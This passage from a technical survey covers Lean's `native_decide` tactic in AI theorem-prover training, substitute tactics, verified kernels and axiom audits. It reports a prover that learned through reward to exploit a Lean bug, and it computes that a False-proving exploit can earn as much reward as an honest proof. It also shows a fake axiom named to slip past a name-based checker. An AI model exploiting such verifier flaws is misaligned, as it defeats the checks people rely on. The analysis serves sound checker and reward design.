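The first three proofs check 20 numbers. `interval_cases` does this by creating a separate goal for each value of `n`. The last proof, which a mathematician would prefer, covers every natural number by checking four remainders. A strict checker rejects only the first proof and gives the other three the same reward, so the ban itself gives the prover no reason to find the general argument.

Trained provers do use this kind of enumeration. One miniF2F problem asks for a proof that $x \le -449$, where $x$ is a negative integer and $24x$ leaves remainder 15 when divided by 1199. Goedel-Prover-V2 assumed the opposite and had `interval_cases` test all 448 values from −448 to −1. That proof would pass an axiom audit. Gu and colleagues found that a single call to `omega` was enough, and it cut the checking time from 2.5 seconds to 0.5. Goedel-Prover-V2 did not find the shorter proof in 64 attempts.

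Pressure for shorter proofs can make brute-force search worse. In another problem, two positive integers have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, and the task is to show that their sum is at least 72. The original proof tried each value of the first number up to 71. A quick arithmetic check eliminated 69 of these cases, so only two needed a search over the second number. The shortened proof dropped the check and searched all the pairs, up to 5,041 of them. It looked simpler but took 74.6 seconds to check, compared with 4.9 for the original.

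The shorter proof would fail under a 60-second limit, while the original would pass even a 13-second one. In this example, the time limit discourages brute force, and the ban on `native_decide` has no effect. When Gu and colleagues instead selected proofs for how little computation they needed, measured in Lean's own units, the short but slow proofs disappeared. Their miniF2F proofs still became 81.3% shorter on average.

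When the range is too large for the kernel to check directly, a ban can force a proof to use general lemmas. The project on powerful numbers described in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* needed such lemmas to make the search small enough for the kernel, and the remaining search was still large. Because this was a deliberate engineering effort rather than the output of a prover trained by reward, it shows what is possible under a ban but not what a prover would learn.

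DeepSeek's proof about numbers with three divisors shows the same mixture on a small scale. These cases suggest that a prover will switch to permitted tactics for brute force when the calculation fits the time limit. It needs a structural argument only when the calculation takes too long, and then it may find no proof and get no learning signal.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare two copies of the same prover, one trained with `native_decide` allowed and one with it banned. Any claim about how much the ban helps or harms a trained prover must therefore be inferred from how the reward is calculated and from experiments on other rules.

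None of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 438 released miniF2F proofs use `native_decide`, while 11 of Kimina-Prover's 197 do, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a ban because the models differ in other ways. They have 671 billion and 72 billion parameters, respectively, and were trained on different data. To teach the models to reason about proofs, the DeepSeek team turned informal proofs into formal outlines, whereas the Kimina team started from complete formal proofs and had a general-purpose model reconstruct the reasoning behind them. Each team also chose which of its successful proofs to release.

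The two provers may have trained under the same rules. DeepSeek's checker seems to have relied on Lean's warnings, and `native_decide` produces none, so the checker would probably have accepted it. In that case, both provers could use `native_decide`, and a ban doesn't explain the difference between them.

A proper test would start with one model and train several copies under each rule, using the same problems, time limit and number of attempts. A third group could start without the ban and have it added halfway through training. Researchers would then evaluate all the copies with the same strict checker. They would need to record the scores, how often each tactic appears, how long the kernel takes and how many problems have no successful attempt.

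The choice of test problems would largely determine whether such an experiment could detect an effect. Kimina rarely used `native_decide` in its released miniF2F proofs, and prover scores on that benchmark can shift by a few problems for no clear reason. He and colleagues found the miniF2F test results too inconsistent at their scale and relied mainly on 200 held-out theorems from their own dataset. The ban's effect would be easier to detect on finite counting problems, where `native_decide` is most useful.

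## Whether compiled computation should be allowed, and what can replace it

Nobody has measured how much a ban on `native_decide` hurts a prover's performance, so people base their arguments about the tactic on their experience of Lean and the kind of mathematics they do. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, doesn't allow it in that project. In the thread that Meiburg started, he called this decision "very cheap for me" because the proof is conceptual and needs no big calculation. Some theorems, though, have no known proof without a big calculation. *Proofs by computation* (Mitra, 2025) lists several, including the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map).

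### What practitioners want

The fullest debate took place in December 2025, in a thread GasStationManager opened about AI-written proofs. Thomas Bloom asked why Lean has a tactic that can prove false statements. Yaël Dillies suggested thinking of the tactic as a family of axioms that together amount to trusting every non-Lean implementation of the Lean functions one uses.

Kim Morrison wanted people to keep reminding the owners of AI provers to offer a control for `native_decide` that is "off by default". Nobody in the thread objected, and Harmonic's chief executive had already said that Aristotle could do without the tactic without losing much. But switching it off in a finished model doesn't undo training, so a prover that learned to finish its calculations with `native_decide` may have few other ways to finish them.

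Mirek Olšák thought `native_decide` should eventually become trusted, because the kernel will never match the speed of compiled code. Olšák proposed verifying the compiler as a long-term project. The tactic could deal with false replacements by tracking which unsafe functions it ran, or a safe version could use only a vetted part of the compiler. A user worried about the endless numbers that `partial` functions can produce could imagine each one as $10^{100}$, or any other number too large to reach by counting.

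Weiyi Wang replied by pointing to the faulty `Shrink` conversion in Mathlib. Fixing it didn't provide a way to catch the next such mistake. Olšák answered that people would have to keep bad replacements out of the vetted part, and that the tactic should report whenever it ran anything outside that part.

Henrik Böving rejected the plan to verify the compiler because he thought having to repair proofs whenever the code changed would burden its developers too much. Separate native engines that people could trust seemed more realistic to him, and Olšák did not object to them.

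The cost of writing such proofs has probably fallen since then. In May 2025, Voss guessed that verifying the compiler might take tens of millions of dollars of labour, and GasStationManager expected AI to do much of that work. AI has since written and verified a complete Lean kernel, described below. That doesn't answer Böving's point about upkeep, although AI could presumably repair the proofs too. There is also a technical obstacle, because Lean separately translates the programmer's definition of a function into a kernel version and a compiled version, and Carneiro pointed out that it doesn't store the original definition. Someone who has only the saved files can't fully reconstruct how the two versions are related.

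Böving defended using `native_decide` for its speed, as long as no third party can inject code into what it runs. A verification project can easily meet this condition, but a prover in training is such a third party, because it writes the proof and sometimes the definitions. Böving's argument therefore supports `bv_decide`, which always runs the same checking code, much more strongly than it supports unrestricted `native_decide`.

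GasStationManager proposed allowing `native_decide` and having an AI look for a second proof without it. A use of the tactic would count as verified once Lean had accepted an ordinary proof of the same goal. The author could keep both proofs, the native one for speed and the ordinary one for security. Böving objected that the record of a large computation would overwhelm the kernel. GasStationManager agreed and said the proposal was mainly for the small calculations in AI-written proofs.

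Banning `native_decide` doesn't always reduce how much people have to trust. *Checks for correctness*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started, concerns a project that worked out which of many algebraic laws imply which others. Lean had checked 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, but an unverified computation combined them to settle the remaining cases. The participants had discussed a final theorem that would bring this step into Lean. Shreyas Srinivas, who had opposed `native_decide` in the project because lean4checker rejected it, recalled that the unfinished theorem used it. Compiled code inside Lean would at least have used the same definitions as the rest of the formal proof.

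### The replacement trial

To find the second proofs, GasStationManager wrote instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent tries to replace one `native_decide` in a file with an explicit proof, and the user can repeat this until none are left. If other methods fail, the agent should trace the computation by working out the steps the compiled program would take and then proving them in Lean.

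For a small calculation, a replacement can be very short. To find the exponent of 2 in 8, as one of Aristotle's proofs does, a library lemma about powers of primes is enough:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : padicValNat 2 8 = 3 := by
  have h : (8 : ℕ) = 2 ^ 3 := by norm_num
  rw [h, padicValNat.prime_pow]
```

GasStationManager tried the agent on Aristotle's solutions from the 2025 olympiad and on a few of Kimina's published miniF2F proofs. The agent eventually succeeded on all of them, though some took longer than others. The trial was informal, and GasStationManager did not report running times, costs or the number of failed tries. Aristotle's files contain 16 uses of the tactic and Kimina's release has 11 proofs with it, so the trial probably covered a few dozen calculations at most.

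The result suggests that a ban excludes few olympiad theorems. It is weaker evidence of what a prover would do under a ban, because the agent was a general-purpose model that could keep trying, whereas a prover in training gets a fixed number of attempts. Olšák also warned that a native calculation is hard to follow in logical steps once `decide` has failed, and suggested asking the agent about the goal at that point without giving it the whole proof.

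### Evaluation that leaves a proof

Morrison hoped that new automation in 2026 would "wean the AIs off native_decide" by producing efficient kernel proofs of small calculations. In February, Różowski (2026), in *Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly*, announced a tactic of this kind. It needs no extra axiom and no trust in the compiler. This is a lightly rewritten version of an example from the announcement:

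```lean
def slowFib (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 1
  | k + 2 => slowFib (k + 1) + slowFib k

example : slowFib 200 % 3 = 0 := by cbv
```

The function computes Fibonacci numbers, and the example shows that 3 divides the 200th. `rfl` fails on it. Compiled code would do no better, because each call makes two more, for a total of about $9 \times 10^{41}$ calls. Since `cbv` succeeds, it must reuse earlier results. A slower evaluator can therefore sometimes finish a calculation that `native_decide` never would.

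The `cbv` tactic is named for "call by value", which means evaluating a function's arguments before the function itself. Lean keeps proved equations for each function, such as `slowFib (k + 2) = slowFib (k + 1) + slowFib k`. Lean's *Cbv Evaluator* describes how the tactic uses these equations to rewrite an expression step by step, building a proof as it goes. The tactic evaluates the condition of an `if` before its branches, so it can skip the branch it doesn't need. Because it works from the equations, it also doesn't have to unfold the termination proofs that often block `decide`.

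The related tactic `decide_cbv` handles decidable propositions. Różowski used it to prove that 15 is not a power of a prime, after another user found that `decide` got stuck on this. It also proved that 111111111111111155 is not a power of a prime. This case is easier than the number's size suggests, because the number is divisible by 5 and a search for a prime factor could stop almost at once.

Users can also give `cbv` a faster method by marking a theorem with the `cbv_eval` attribute. The theorem must state that two expressions are equal, and the tactic then replaces one with the other. For example, someone could prove once that a fast way of listing divisors agrees with Mathlib's slow definition, and later calculations could use the fast one. The compiler's `csimp` attribute does something similar but does not record the axioms the theorem depends on. With `cbv`, the theorem becomes part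 of the proof, so an audit can find those axioms.

Lean 4.30.0 removed the experimental label from `cbv` in May and added a step limit that users can set (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.30.0*, 2026). The tactic still can't evaluate everything, and it may have to leave a function's argument unevaluated if the type of the result depends on that argument. `cbv` targets the well-founded recursion that made most of Aristotle's 16 uses hard to replace, but nobody seems to have reported trying it on those proofs.

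The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) raises a more basic objection to this approach. It argues that storing a computation as a long chain of equations is a design error, and that an independent check should run the computation again. `decide +kernel` works this way, storing a short proof and making the kernel repeat the computation, while `cbv` stores a justification for its rewriting steps. The difference hardly matters for a small calculation, but a proof with millions of recorded steps could overload the kernel in the way Böving described.

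### Certificates

Sometimes a prover can avoid repeating a search by recording what it found. To show that 1,000,001 isn't prime, an outside program can look for a factor, and the kernel then only has to multiply:

```lean
theorem has_factors :
    ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 1000001 :=
  ⟨101, 9901, by decide⟩
```

The two factors are the certificate. Nobody has to trust the program that found them, so it can be fast and badly written. This works well when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A proof that no answer exists usually needs a much longer certificate, because it has to cover the whole search.

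The Lean Language Reference reports that version 4.29.0 greatly reduced the memory `bv_decide` needs to check such long certificates. Its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that a new preprocessor made `bv_decide` up to six times faster on some large problems. Neither change helps a proof pass a strict audit, which still requires the kernel to check the certificate, for instance through an explicit proof like *PBLean*'s.

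In Voss's thread, Carneiro suggested another substitute, a "super_norm_num" that would handle pure computation without running hand-written replacement code. `norm_num` already does this for ordinary arithmetic. Rute thought such a tactic could start with the most common uses of `native_decide` and gradually cover more.

### Faster kernels and separate evaluators

Srinivas recalled asking Joachim Breitner about having two kernels, a fast, less trusted one and a slow, more trusted one. The fast kernel would still leave out most of the compiler, so it would require trusting much less code than `native_decide` does.

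Another proof assistant, Rocq (formerly Coq), has a fast evaluator called `vm_compute`. In Mitra's thread, Chris Bailey doubted that more programming time alone would give Lean one. When Lean's kernel evaluates an expression, it must repeatedly work out types and test whether expressions are equal. Bailey had spent a while adapting a different evaluation method, but it had to convert its results back into ordinary expressions too often to save time. He also noted that Rocq's evaluator adds a lot of code that users must trust.

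Developers can speed up Lean's existing kernel instead. Adding special routines for common operations is risky, and Carneiro said it had caused two soundness bugs. Version 4.34.0 made a safer change by rewriting the definitions of "and", "or" and "not" so that the kernel evaluates them much faster. Compiled code is improving too. The Lean Language Reference describes new replacements that let it check a claim about every number below 2,000,000 without taking quadratic time, but they don't speed up the kernel.

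Rute had proposed making the kernel faster and proving each improvement correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) shows that this can work. Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. On the whole of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds. This is a good result for a verified program, but `native_decide` can speed up calculations by several orders of magnitude. Mathlib also bans native proofs, so this test contains none of the calculations that people most want to speed up.

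Con-leche is itself a compiled Lean program, which complicates the case against compiled code. Anyone who relies on its verdict trusts Lean's compiler and runtime, at least for this one program. Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The result, con-ron, is built with a different compiler, so the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both. Someone could protect a native calculation the same way by compiling it with two unrelated compilers.

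The official kernel has also had soundness bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that the halving and $3n + 1$ process from earlier always reaches 1. The disproof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting a different bug in each. Lean 4.34.0 then fixed three more bugs that allowed proofs of `False`, which OpenAI's internal models had found. One was in the Lean runtime, which compiled programs also use.

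This weakens the idea that kernel proofs are safe and native ones aren't. But each of the three new exploits needed specially constructed input, and for each one at least one other kernel was, or seems to have been, unaffected. When a proof relies on a native axiom, those kernels have no computation to recheck. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to. DeepSeek's small prover did learn to exploit a Lean bug, but it learned this through its reward and probably didn't plan to.

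| Substitute | What it recovers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `decide +kernel` | Finite checks of moderate size with definitions the kernel can unfold | Long searches; functions that get stuck |
| `cbv` and `decide_cbv` | Small and medium calculations, including many that use well-founded recursion | Calculations with too many steps to record |
| Certificate checked by the kernel | Answers that are hard to find but easy to check; moderate SAT problems | Very large certificates |
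| Certificate checked by compiled code | Large SAT and bit-string problems | Everything, under a strict audit |
| Verified kernel | The same proofs as the official kernel, with less to trust | Calculations that need the speed of compiled code |

### Native first, kernel at the end

A two-stage rule would let a prover use `native_decide` while it searches but accept only a kernel proof at the end. Rute suggested something close to this in May 2025, treating native results as a first approximation to the truth. The same month, in Rothgang's thread, Damiano Testa wished that `native_decide` would suggest a safe proof whenever it found a good one.

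During a search, the native check can stop a prover from wasting time on false claims. Suppose it proposes 100 lemmas that a calculation can settle, and 20 are true. A compiled check takes 1 second, and an attempt at a kernel proof takes 100. Attempting all the lemmas costs 10,000 seconds, but checking them natively first costs

$$100 \times 1 + 20 \times 100 = 2{,}100 \text{ seconds}.$$

If compiled code wrongly approves a lemma, the prover loses 100 seconds trying to prove it, and if it wrongly rejects one, the prover may miss a useful step. Neither mistake puts a false theorem in the final result, because everything still has to pass the kernel. The rule therefore accepts the same proofs as a ban on compiled code would, and it may help the prover find more of them. It doesn't help with theorems for which no kernel proof fits the time limit.

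Training is harder to arrange. If only the finished kernel proof earns a reward, problems with no such proof still teach the prover nothing. A team could instead pay a smaller reward, $c$, for a valid native proof. Take the group of eight from the previous section, with two kernel proofs, three native proofs and three failures. GRPO would give these scores:

| Proofs | Score with $c = 0.25$ | Score with $c = 0.5$ |
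|---|---|---|
| Two that pass the kernel alone | +1.67 | +1.44 |
| Three that need `native_decide` | −0.24 | +0.16 |
| Three that fail | −0.87 | −1.12 |

With $c = 0.25$, the update favours kernel proofs and discourages native ones, but less strongly than it discourages failures. If the group has three native proofs, five failures and no kernel proof, the native proofs score

$$\frac{c - \tfrac{3}{8}c}{c\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{8} \cdot \tfrac{5}{8}}} \approx +1.29$$

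for any positive $c$, because $c$ cancels. The prover can then learn from native proofs when it has nothing better, and gradually move away from them once kernel proofs appear.

The same cancellation also applies to exploits. Suppose one attempt in eight uses a mismatch in compiled code to prove `False`, and the other seven fail. Even with $c = 0.01$, that attempt scores +2.65, as much as an honest success. Making the partial reward small therefore gives almost no protection. A safer rule would withhold the reward until another system had proved the same calculation in the kernel, as GasStationManager's agent did. However, this would add a slow search to every training step.

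No published training pipeline appears to use a two-stage rule for `native_decide`. *Goedel-Architect* uses a similar rule for `sorry`, which it allows in plans and removes from finished proofs. GasStationManager's trial tested only the replacement step, on proofs that other systems had already completed.

### Accepting some native axioms

An evaluator could also decide which native results to accept. This made little sense under the old design. In May 2025, Carneiro called the general axiom "pretty much useless from a trust perspective" except for checking that a proof didn't use it, because it covered an unlimited set of extensions to the compiler. Since the 2026 redesign, each native calculation has had its own axiom, which states the result. Breitner mentioned in the thread he started that users can click on an axiom's name to jump to the tactic that added it. Morrison suggested giving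 each axiom a short explanation of what the reader has to trust.

This makes manual review practical for a small collection. A reader could confirm each calculation in Kimina's 11 proofs by hand or with `cbv`. The list of axioms then shows what work is left, and replacing the last one produces a proof that passes a strict audit. Training involves far more proofs. The run by He and colleagues, with 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems, would produce 307,200 attempted proofs in a single pass.

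Automatic rules exist, but they mostly depend on names. On Lean 4.29.0 and later, AXLE lets a user accept every native axiom of a theorem `bigSum` with the pattern `bigSum._native.native_decide.*`. Its documentation warns against using such patterns with untrusted code, because an attacker can declare an axiom with a matching name:

```lean
axiom bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_9 : False
```

Comparator's page on the package index Reservoir describes its list of permitted axioms. The list suits axioms whose names are known in advance, but a native axiom gets its name when the solver's file compiles, so the judge would have to add it to the list after seeing the solution.

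A better rule would depend on what the axiom states. The checker could require the axiom to state that a calculation equals `true`, which would exclude the fake axiom above. It could also require the calculation to use only functions from trusted libraries, then compile and run it again in a clean environment that the prover can't change. This would come close to what Meiburg wanted in February 2025, a way to trust Lean's compiler and core library without trusting the user's own code.

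A clean run would still repeat any mistake in the libraries, as the `Shrink` error showed. To address such mistakes, Carneiro wanted Lean to report which replacement functions each native calculation used, much as `#print axioms` reports axioms. The compiler would have to record these functions as it works, because some can't be identified afterwards. The new axioms record only the calculation's result, not the replacement functions it used.

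`bv_decide` is the easiest case for selective acceptance, because its checking code is fixed. AXLE already has a separate setting that accepts axioms from `bv_decide` and rejects those from `native_decide`. Instead of relying on an axiom's name, a judge can extract the formula and certificate from the axiom's statement and rerun the checker.
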